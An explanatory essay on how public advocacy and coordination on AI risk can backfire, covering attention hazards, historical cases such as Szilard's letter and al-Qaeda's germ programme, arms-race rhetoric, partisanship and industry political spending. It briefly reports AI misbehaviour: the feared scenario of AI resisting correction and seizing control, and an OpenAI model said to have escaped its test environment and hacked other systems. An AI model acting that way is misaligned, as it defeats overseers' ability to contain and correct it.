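# Strategic risks of public advocacy and coordination in AI safety, and norms for consulting others before acting

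## Who acts publicly on AI risk, and why some fear it could do harm

Advocacy on AI risk is any attempt to change what the public, officials or companies think or do about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. For example, the campaign group ControlAI lobbies British parliamentarians, and says more than 100 of them support its call for stronger safeguards (IBTimes UK, *From #AISlop to Parliament*). Coordination is an agreement among several actors, such as AI companies or governments, to act together. Presidents Biden and Xi, for example, agreed to limit the role of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) ranks that agreement among the Biden administration's most significant work on AI abroad. Campaigners often use advocacy to ask for coordination. The organisers of a march of about 400 people in San Francisco in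 July 2026 demanded only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a pause if every other major company credibly does the same (Financial Express, *'Stop AI Race'*, 2026).

People who act publicly on AI risk mean to reduce it. Others who share their fears have long worried that a public warning, a protest or a badly designed agreement could increase the risk, and this worry helped keep the AI safety field quiet until about 2023.

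The central fear concerns AI systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system has the aims its makers intend. A system with other aims, once capable enough, could resist correction, take control from people and in the worst case kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem longer than almost anyone, expects this to happen if development continues (MIRI, 2024). Others worry more about misuse, such as terrorists designing a pathogen with a model's help.

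### The actors

Some public warnings about AI come from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all warned publicly about the risk of extinction from AI. Some of their employees have gone further and quit. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted the companies to decide responsibly by themselves. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter about a world "in peril". Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached a far larger audience than either, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*.

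Outside the labs, the best-known voices are scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Policy groups such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute write statements and talk to legislators. Other groups organise protests. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started one of them, PauseAI, in 2023. It calls for a temporary pause in frontier development and does not allow its members to break the law. By PauseAI's account, which Transformer repeated in *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, two activists founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI's members have since blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

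Much of the field's money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with roots in the movement, pays for work on AI risk among other causes. Little of the money has gone to street campaigns. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls these campaigns very underfunded compared with the rest of the field, though Gates founded a group that runs them and is not a neutral judge.

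Opponents of regulation also have different motives. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* distinguishes effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly for medicine and prosperity, from a "tech right" that mainly wants the United States to stay ahead of China. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend without limit on elections). In February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million to a rival committee, Public First, which backs candidates who want stricter oversight, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The AI industry therefore has no single position on regulation, and neither do the people who worry about AI. Researchers in AI ethics, such as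 Timnit Gebru, want attention on harms that AI already causes, and some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

### From private meetings to mass campaigns

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings better morals. Yudkowsky then looked into the safety problem and decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute changed course. It later believed that its original project would have made things worse. For most of the next two decades, it did research, built a community around AI safety, and spoke mainly to technical people who might help.

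Other groups also preferred private discussion. When the Future of Life Institute brought leading AI builders to Puerto Rico in January 2015, it admitted no media and let nobody share a speaker's remarks without that speaker's permission. These rules were meant to encourage candid discussion, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). An open letter followed, but it called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and few AI builders would have objected to signing it.

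In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Grace described a "quasi-taboo" among people who worried about extinction on the idea of asking AI builders to slow down. The reasons she heard included that restraint would mostly affect careful companies and countries and so hand the lead to reckless ones, that worldwide coordination looked hopeless, and that agitation would antagonise friends inside the labs whose goodwill the safety community needed. Grace thought many of the reasons were at least somewhat wrong, and pointed out that "slowing down" could mean something as ordinary as labs agreeing in advance on precautions for particular situations. She also warned that she had seen only part of a large community.

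The taboo did not last long. ChatGPT had come out a few weeks before her essay, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had. The organisers kept the statement short so that experts who disagreed on specifics could all sign it. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* called it a "coming-out" for some executives, because they had until then voiced such concerns only in private.

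The same year, MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. It said it had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time, and that the public and officials had received its arguments better than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME* magazine's site for a week. Lisa Thiergart, who was at MIRI, disagreed with the decision on the record. She thought research was the institute's greater strength in the longer run, and she expected persuading lab decision-makers and scientists to achieve more than regulation over the next few years.

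Governments then became less interested in AI safety. The G7's statement on AI in 2025 did not contain the word "safety", and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Campaigners turned to a wider public. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) carries the names of trade unions and Christian organisations as well as PauseAI and ControlAI.

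The marches also grew. A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. A joint march in February 2026 drew about 300, by the estimate in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and one on 21 November drew roughly 1,000, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026). These crowds were small for London, and far more people heard about AI risk through the news in September 2026, when Coxon resigned and the heads of several labs called for slower development.

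### Backfire, backlash and failure

An action backfires when it leaves its goal further away than inaction would have. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, gives an example in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. A first-year medical student finds a badly injured pedestrian, announces that they know first aid and starts treatment. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that somebody is already helping and does not call. The student's first aid may well be better than nothing, but it does harm compared with the alternative, which was treatment by an experienced doctor. 80,000 Hours adds that the ambulance is now free for somebody who may need it more, so a full assessment would have to include that person too.

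The student would probably believe that they had helped, and campaigners can make the same mistake. If a group wins a weak law on AI when a stronger bill would have passed without its campaign, the campaign backfired, but the group may still celebrate because nobody will ever see the stronger law. It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that a campaign backfired, as someone might after seeing governments lose interest in AI safety in 2025, following the warnings of 2023. Kraus points instead to the Trump administration, competition with China, industry lobbying and the growing profits from AI. France had turned against strict rules by late 2023, a year before Trump's election and around the time that it gained a promising AI company. The order of events does not show whether governments would have lost interest without the warnings.

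Backlash is organised or widespread opposition that an action provokes. An action can be worthwhile even if the backlash does serious damage. The clearest recent example involves Leading the Future, a committee that opposes regulation. It spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026, and Bores lost. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the race also mobilised AI safety advocates and angered OpenAI's employees, and that Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million. Whether the spending backfired depends on how many legislators concluded that writing an AI law is dangerous, and no one has counted them.

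Plain failure is more common than either, and less harmful. Silicon Valley did not heed the letter of March 2023, as Semafor recalled in *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The letter missed its stated aim, but the labs would presumably have kept training without it, so their refusal is no evidence that it did harm. The reasons that Grace collected do not separate failure from harm. One is that world coordination is hopeless, which would make a campaign for it a waste of effort. Another is that restraint hands the lead to reckless developers, in which case the campaign would make catastrophe more likely. Only the second kind of argument gives someone who fears AI a reason to oppose a campaign that uses none of their own time or resources.

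### What makes a field fragile

80,000 Hours calls a field fragile when one participant's mistake can set back everybody's work. Global health is fairly robust because it is enormous, people accept it as legitimate, and its practitioners can often measure whether they are succeeding. A new field is more fragile because it has no established reputation to help it withstand a scandal. Poor feedback also makes a field fragile, because people who are doing harm do not find out. If experts disagree and the problem is hard to measure, outsiders judge the subject by the people who work on it. If the field is in conflict with another group, that group can present one person's mistake as typical of the whole field. 80,000 Hours also lists fields that handle sensitive information and fields that are going unexpectedly well, since a random shock to the latter is more likely to hurt than to help.

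The 80,000 Hours article concluded that policy and strategy for transformative AI "might be the very riskiest" area it recommends. The problem's legitimacy is disputed, its reputation is unsettled, success is hard to measure, and much of the work consists of getting groups with conflicting interests to cooperate. The first version dates from October 2018, and *New article* (2018), which announced it, stressed how much the first few people in a neglected field influence its reputation and who joins later. 80,000 Hours has since revised the article, but the field has changed more, and these features have not all changed in the same direction.

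AI risk is no longer an obscure topic. In the NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, two-thirds of voters said that AI will harm society more than it helps. A newcomer's clumsy speech can no longer set the public's first impression of AI risk, as it perhaps could have in 2018. However, much of the public's concern is about data centres, jobs and hacking, and it does not mean that the public trusts the people who warn of extinction. Their legitimacy is still disputed at a high level. In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Kraus describes a belief in some Republican circles that "AI safety" is a polite name for left-wing social policy.

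People who act publicly on AI risk still get poor feedback on what works. Saunders, Sharma and Coxon all left frontier labs and publicly explained why, but only Coxon's departure became national news, and Understanding AI could not firmly explain why. Election results are also hard to interpret. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won their seats, compared with 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, but Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats. Both groups claimed success.

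Experts agree more than they used to, at least about the problem. The 2023 statement showed that many leading scientists take the risk of extinction seriously, but it proposed no remedies, and a sizeable school of thought regards AI as a powerful but normal technology. Allies disagree as sharply as opponents do. Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both demanded restrictions on AI at the same conference in September 2026, but Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether.

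The conflict with opponents has become much more serious. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and a group with that much money can exploit scandals like those the field has already had. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent donor to effective altruist causes, is in prison for fraud. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices after alleged threats from a man with links to Stop AI, although the group denounced him and alerted the authorities.

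On balance, the field has outgrown the risks of being small and unknown, but the risks from poor feedback and powerful opponents are at least as serious as before. An ordinary mistake now gets little notice because so many other people are speaking, but a conspicuous one reaches a national audience. Anyone planning a public step on AI risk therefore has to ask how it could make matters worse. They also have to ask who should decide whether to take it, because most of the people a mistake would harm will have had no say in the plan.

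## How a warning can speed up the thing it warns against

A person who warns that AI could overpower humanity is also telling the audience that AI will be extraordinarily powerful. Most of the audience may conclude that nobody should build it yet. A few may conclude that they had better build it first, and if those few run companies or governments, the warning could bring the danger closer. The argument has four premises:

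1. A warning that AI could be catastrophically powerful also tells people that it is powerful.
2. Some of the people who hear the warning can build advanced AI or pay for it.
3. Some of those people will want to have it before anyone else does.
4. Their extra effort adds more danger than the warning removes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public warning has a 10% chance of winning a delay that cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. It also has a 2% chance of reaching someone who then starts a new project that raises the risk by five points. The expected benefit is 0.2 points and the expected harm is 0.1, so the warning is worthwhile even though it might start a project. If there is a four-in-five chance that this person would have started the project anyway, the expected harm from the warning falls to 0.02 points. Nobody knows the real numbers, but showing that somebody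 sped up after hearing a warning isn't enough to show that the warning did more harm than good.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

The term for this problem is "information hazard," which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be detailed, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea. For example, a capable physicist who hears that splitting atoms could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest.

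An attention hazard is an information hazard in which the information is already public and the risk comes from pointing to it. Bostrom reasons that an enemy has to search through many possible ways to do damage, most of them poor, and that anyone who publicly identifies the best ones shortens the search. A government that talks mainly about defending itself against viruses, for example, suggests to its enemies that viruses deserve more study than explosives or chemicals.

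Public information can go unnoticed for years, as it did during the Second World War. Physicists building a nuclear reactor needed a material to slow neutrons down, and graphite works well, but the Germans had measured it wrongly and rejected it. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in a leading journal in 1940, and that the Germans apparently never noticed. They kept relying on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Telling the Germans about the Soviet paper would have revealed no secret, but it might have helped them a great deal.

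A researcher who publishes a new method for training more capable AI models creates an information hazard but no attention hazard, because outsiders didn't already know the method. Lab heads have already told legislators that superhuman AI may be close, so a campaigner who repeats this to them creates at most an attention hazard.

Secrecy also has risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an enemy who notices the secrecy may infer that the idea is valuable. Ord gives two examples from the American bomb programme. In 1940 the Soviets noticed that prominent physicists' names had started to disappear from journals, and realised that the United States must be working on a bomb. In 1945 the US government released a public report on the programme, then cut a sentence about a problem with reactors from the second release. The Soviets compared the two versions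 line by line and learned from the cut that the problem was important.

### From hearing a warning to joining a race

How much a warning gives away depends on what the speaker describes. Saying that AI could kill everyone gives a rival state little reason to build it, whereas saying that AI could give one country lasting military dominance gives that state a goal. An estimate that somebody could reach the goal within three years also makes it look affordable. Ord calls the mere fact that atomic weapons were feasible one of the most important secrets of the war. Governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, and they were reluctant to spend a fortune on a weapon that might never work. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked.

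Few people who hear a warning about a dangerous technology have the means to build it. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US GDP in 1944 and employed almost one in a thousand Americans at its peak. Frontier AI also needs a great deal of money, specialised chips and scarce researchers, so most people who see a march or a television interview could not join the race even if they wanted to. But a head of government or a billionaire might also see it, and one such person could be enough to speed up the race.

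Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI that nobody can control would kill the people who built it as well as their enemies, so a government that believed everything MIRI says would gain nothing by winning the race. To want to race, a government has to believe that AI will be powerful, and also either doubt that it will be uncontrollable or trust its own engineers to control it better than a rival's would. Both beliefs are common. A warning is therefore most dangerous when its audience accepts that AI will be powerful but not that they would lose control of it. The claim about power is easier to accept because politicians and investors already want it to be true.

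It is also uncertain whether each new competitor adds danger. More competitors may leave everyone less time for safety, as a formal model of a race between teams suggests. But a new project needs researchers and chips, and if it takes them from the leading labs, it could slow those labs down.

### Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in February 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause a huge explosion. He believed scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction and tried to push the idea out of his mind, as he recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*. But he kept worrying that German scientists might not have the same scruples.

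In November 1939, two months after Germany invaded Poland, Joseph Rotblat raised the subject of an atomic bomb with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and his colleague in Liverpool. Three days later Chadwick told him they would go ahead in secret and gave him two assistants. According to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, their experiments contributed to the MAUD Report, a 1941 British study that helped persuade the Americans to build a bomb.

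Rotblat wanted Britain to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. When he reached Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in early 1944, he saw how enormous the effort was and realised Germany could hardly match it. He left at the end of that year, after learning that the Germans had given up long before. He was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for moral reasons during the war. He called the experience traumatic in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985).

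Rotblat's months of silence hid very little, because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published evidence that a chain reaction was possible in *Nature* in March and April 1939. His decision to speak probably changed little either. Britain would almost certainly have investigated the bomb without him, perhaps a little more slowly. Two other physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a secret memorandum to the government, which Ord credits with starting the British programme. Frisch later said that the idea was reasonably obvious and that some German had very probably had it too. Rotblat's case is better evidence that fear makes people want to be first. He and Frisch both dreaded the weapon but helped to make it because they dreaded a German monopoly more.

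### Szilard and Einstein's letter

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, saw its military use, and gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Over the next six years, only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, is known to have had the idea. After the news that uranium atoms could split became public in January 1939, three more physicists independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week. Secrecy then required all of them to cooperate. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to keep quiet, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused.

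According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's study of Szilard, Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. German officials held a secret meeting on the subject one week after his second paper. This is the clearest case in the story of a publication starting a race, but Joliot-Curie published a new measurement, not a warning. The measurement showed that each split atom released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going.

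That summer Szilard decided to alert the US government. In a letter signed by Albert Einstein, the two men told President Roosevelt that a chain reaction would soon be possible and might lead to bombs. They were not sure the bombs would be practical. They thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel into an enemy port by boat (Library of Congress, 2020). Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939.

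The committee achieved little. By early 1941 it had still not convinced the government's scientific administrators that a bomb was worth trying to build. The United States spent about $15 million on the work in the three years after the letter, and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after that. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, points out that Roosevelt had heard about fission before the letter came, and that something like the committee might have started without it.

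The push to speed up the American work came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to make than the Americans thought. The head of the American committee filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, then flew to the United States and told them about it in person. Wellerstein therefore doubts that the bomb would have arrived at a very different time without the letter. MIRI also finds that the American committee did not cause the later acceleration, although Ord still credits Szilard with the largest part in getting the US government involved at all.

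Germany never came close to a working bomb, partly because so many of its best scientists had fled the Nazis. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Ord thinks the fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time. Germany had committed to the work earlier than the United States, and in April 1942 its physicists achieved net neutron production in a reactor three months before the Americans did.

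The race did have harmful effects that the scientists could have foreseen. Signs of American work slightly hastened the German programme. Soviet spies then copied the Allies' results, and Ord judges that the Western scientists' technical work, begun out of fear of Germany, considerably accelerated the Soviet bomb. The letter caused little of this. Its writers shared a fear that was already spreading among physicists in several countries, and governments would have learned of it some other way.

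### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

In the third case, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, credited the warning. After the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, a journalist in Kabul bought a computer that had apparently belonged to Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief. It contained a message from Zawahiri, dated 15 April 1999, about germ weapons and similar arms. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies, he explained, had kept saying how worried they were that anyone could make such weapons without much difficulty from common materials. He and Atif started a programme the next month, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy.

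Zawahiri did not name the speaker he had in mind, but it may have been William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

Al-Qaeda wanted weapons of mass destruction before the message. It had a committee for them in the early 1990s, and its leader, Osama bin Laden, declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work on such weapons to this longstanding ambition. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, linked its interest to the nerve gas attack that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo carried out on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Terrorists would have heard about that attack whatever American officials said. Without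 the warnings, al-Qaeda would probably still have wanted a weapon of mass destruction, but it might have turned to biological weapons later or put more of its effort into chemical and nuclear ones. This fits Bostrom's account of an attention hazard well, because the warnings helped an enemy who already had a motive choose a method.

The programme failed. It started with a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000, its first scientist could not obtain a deadly strain of anthrax, and the group had to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar when the invasion came. The weapons were much harder to make than Zawahiri's enemies had led him to believe, and even the American and Soviet governments had struggled with them. The exaggeration may have led al-Qaeda to attempt a project beyond its abilities, but nobody who gives such a warning can count on that, because a richer or more skilful group could have learned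 the same thing from the same broadcast.

### The founding of OpenAI

The founding of OpenAI is the closest parallel in AI to Rotblat's decision, and it too is documented in private records. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was almost definitely no, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, as Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* records. They founded OpenAI later that year.

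Musk told a jury in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI back to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", Fortune (2026) reports. But much of the founders' fear concerned the people who would control AI. According to emails quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, could use it to create a dictatorship. A warning about uncontrollable machines could lead the founders to compete with Google only if they also believed that somebody would build the machines regardless and that the machines would be safer under their own control.

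OpenAI's founders very likely brought the present AI race forward, but nobody can measure by how much. Google was already working on AI in 2015, which was why they acted, so some of the race may have happened anyway. But the competition that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT has been far more intense than anything before it. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, says that AI safety activity contributed in varying degrees to the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Schmied still puts the chance that the field has done more good than harm at about 60%, but with very little confidence in the number.

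OpenAI's founding is the best evidence that fear of AI can speed up its development, but it is weaker evidence against public campaigning. The warnings before 2015 went mainly to technical audiences, in which an unusually high proportion of people could build or fund AI. A march reaches far more people, but very few of them could start a frontier lab.

### Talk of an arms race

Governments also hear warnings that a rival country will dominate the world unless they hurry. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race was itself risky because it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

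According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, from the mid-2010s companies mostly invoked a race with China to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law and a set of antitrust reforms in 2022. In the two years or so before 2025, the race also became an argument for subsidies, public investment and export controls. OpenAI argued that permission to train on copyrighted work was a matter of national security.

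Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments give up safety oversight to get ahead, and expect to write the rules later from a position of strength. Abiri objects that the lead does not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In 2011, Bostrom made a similar point about weapons. If secrets leak faster when the gap is wider, a country already far ahead may gain nothing by rushing, and may only hurry both sides towards more destructive weapons.

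Many safety advocates oppose this rhetoric, which was in use for years before they began their mass campaigns. But they and the advocates of a race both describe AI as a source of decisive power, so a politician can accept the safety advocates' description and still conclude that their country should race. Some people make both arguments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. In February 2025 he cited the threat of authoritarian governments using AI to achieve military dominance as a reason to speed up American leadership.

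The AI Now Institute and Abiri rely mainly on statements by companies and officials. These are good evidence of how companies and officials use the idea of a race, but not of how much it changes their decisions. A company that wants less regulation would probably find another argument if China were not competing. Abiri also thinks the idea survives because it suits companies and politicians. Fear of China is also different from fear of AI, and an official who wants to beat China to a powerful technology may never have listened to a warning about losing control of it.

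### Whether companies and governments already know

The main reply to the whole argument is that anyone who could join the race already knows AI is powerful. The heads of the leading labs have said so in public for years. In January 2025 President Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The next month President Macron announced about €110 billion in investment pledges for AI in France, and the European Commission has a €20 billion plan that includes very large computing centres. People who could join the race would learn nothing new about AI's power from another speech, but voters and legislators may still have a lot to learn about its dangers. On this view, nearly all the effect of a warning is now protective.

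Bostrom noted that further discussion can make an already public idea more salient, and governments can know about a technology for years without committing much to it. Roosevelt knew about the atomic bomb in 1939, but his government did not commit serious money until late 1942. A government that now treats AI as one industrial priority among several could decide to treat it as a wartime project. Even small shifts in attention matter because many campaigners want delay. If the best available treaty would delay AI by three years, a warning that brings a state programme forward by one year cancels a third of that delay.

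By 1941, American officials had known for two years that a bomb might be possible, but a specific estimate that it would be easier to build than they thought changed their minds. AI companies provide similar evidence each time they release a better model, and it is more convincing than anything a campaigner could say. The reply is therefore mostly right about companies, whose plans already assume that AI will be very powerful. It is less convincing about governments, because they could spend far more than they do and some may not yet have decided how much AI matters to them. Advocates who speak to officials can reduce the risk by discussing loss of control, which threatens every country, instead of military advantage, and by leaving out technical details that the officials don't need.

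Better evidence would come mainly from private records. Zawahiri's message and Altman's email reveal motives that the two men had not stated in public, and court cases and official inquiries may bring out similar papers from governments. If officials cited a safety warning when they asked for a bigger AI programme, that would strongly support the attention argument. If they already thought AI was just as powerful before the warning, the warning probably made no difference. Spending figures are harder to interpret, because a new model or a rival's announcement often comes out in the same weeks as a warning. The same problem affects any interpretation of the US government's response in autumn 2026. It would help to compare similar countries where a warning received very different amounts of coverage.

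Researchers could also run an experiment in which they brief one group of officials and their staff on the risk of losing control of AI, another on AI's military and economic power, and a third on an unrelated subject. They would then ask everyone how much their country should spend on building AI and how strictly it should regulate AI. If the attention argument is right, the briefing on risk should increase support for both spending and regulation, but if officials already know how powerful AI is, that briefing should increase support only for regulation.

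## How campaigning can create opponents and lose allies

A campaign can do harm even if nobody who hears it wants to build AI. It can turn a political party against AI safety, lead companies to spend heavily on fighting it, or make the people who ask for restraint look dangerous or foolish. Campaigners cannot pass a law or conclude a treaty alone, so they need the cooperation of people who don't already agree with them.

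### Partisanship

Few voters or politicians have studied AI policy, and many judge a proposal by who supports it. If advocates persuade the party in power to adopt some of their ideas, the other party may oppose those ideas because its rivals proposed them, repeal them when it next wins, and distrust the advocates' later proposals. In that case, a modest policy would last only a few years, and the advocates would have lost the support of half the legislature.

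The usual example is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump repealed it in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, quotes the line to show how far political interest had fallen since Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

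Safety advocates argued in 2025 about whether the order had caused the change. Some thought their colleagues' technical advice to the Biden administration had been enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a subject that had been fairly neutral. Others replied that Republicans opposed whatever Biden had supported, but only weakly. A lobbyist who had been talking to Republican congressional staff found they weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were mostly waiting to learn the new administration's position.

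The same lobbyist still considered the order a mistake, because it needed further laws behind it and going around Congress made those laws harder to pass. Without them, a company could have reported that its model looked dangerous and then released it anyway. Defenders of the order answered that Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything soon, and that a company forced to report bad test results has a reason to get better ones. The lobbyist recommended endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. On this view, such advocacy is harmless, so fear of a backlash doesn't justify avoiding advocacy altogether.

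The advice is sensible, but "harmless" is too strong. A bill with sponsors from both parties can still provoke companies to spend against it, or become a weak law that takes the place of a better one. Advocates also don't decide alone whether an issue becomes partisan. In December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. According to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as* (2026), this clarified where each party's factions stood. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency.

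The evidence that Republican opposition would last is weak. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws after Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn campaigned against it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Fiefia defied the White House for months and then won election to the state senate. Whittlestone also lists other reasons why governments may have lost interest, including changes of government, more urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. Any of these could have led to Vance's speech even if Biden had signed nothing.

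A message about AI risk can also appeal to both conservatives and liberals. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious tested messages on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one argument for safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then came to future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, though, and these results don't show whether the message would still work after opponents replied to it.

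Since the November 2026 midterms, the greater danger has been that restricting AI becomes a Democratic cause. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits part of their success to anger over data centres. Many of them campaigned against the technology industry, whose donors mostly backed Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, wants the new majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires".

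A federal law needs 60 votes in the Senate and has to survive a presidential veto, so Democrats cannot regulate AI alone. A party that has just won seats by attacking AI companies may be reluctant to share credit for a law with Republicans. Safety advocates did little to cause this partisan division, which comes more from electricity bills and donors, but it will make the laws they want harder to pass.

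### Money against regulation

A strict AI law would cost a few companies a great deal, while everyone else would share its benefits. The companies therefore have a much stronger reason to pay for a political fight than any single voter has. If they conspicuously defeat even one legislator who wrote an AI law, others may decide to leave the subject alone.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, took this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. It says it and its affiliates raised $125 million that year, including $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz. One affiliate supports Democrats and another Republicans. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) explains that a non-profit arm can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors.

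The spending probably achieved less than its donors hoped. AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois primaries in March 2026 and mostly lost (Brown, 2026). Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores in New York in June, but the winner then promised to pursue the same AI agenda. Groups that favour regulation had spent $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him (Fortune, 2026). One advocate told Axios that the attacks had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of the seat. That is possible, but people on the losing side of an election often look for something positive in the result.

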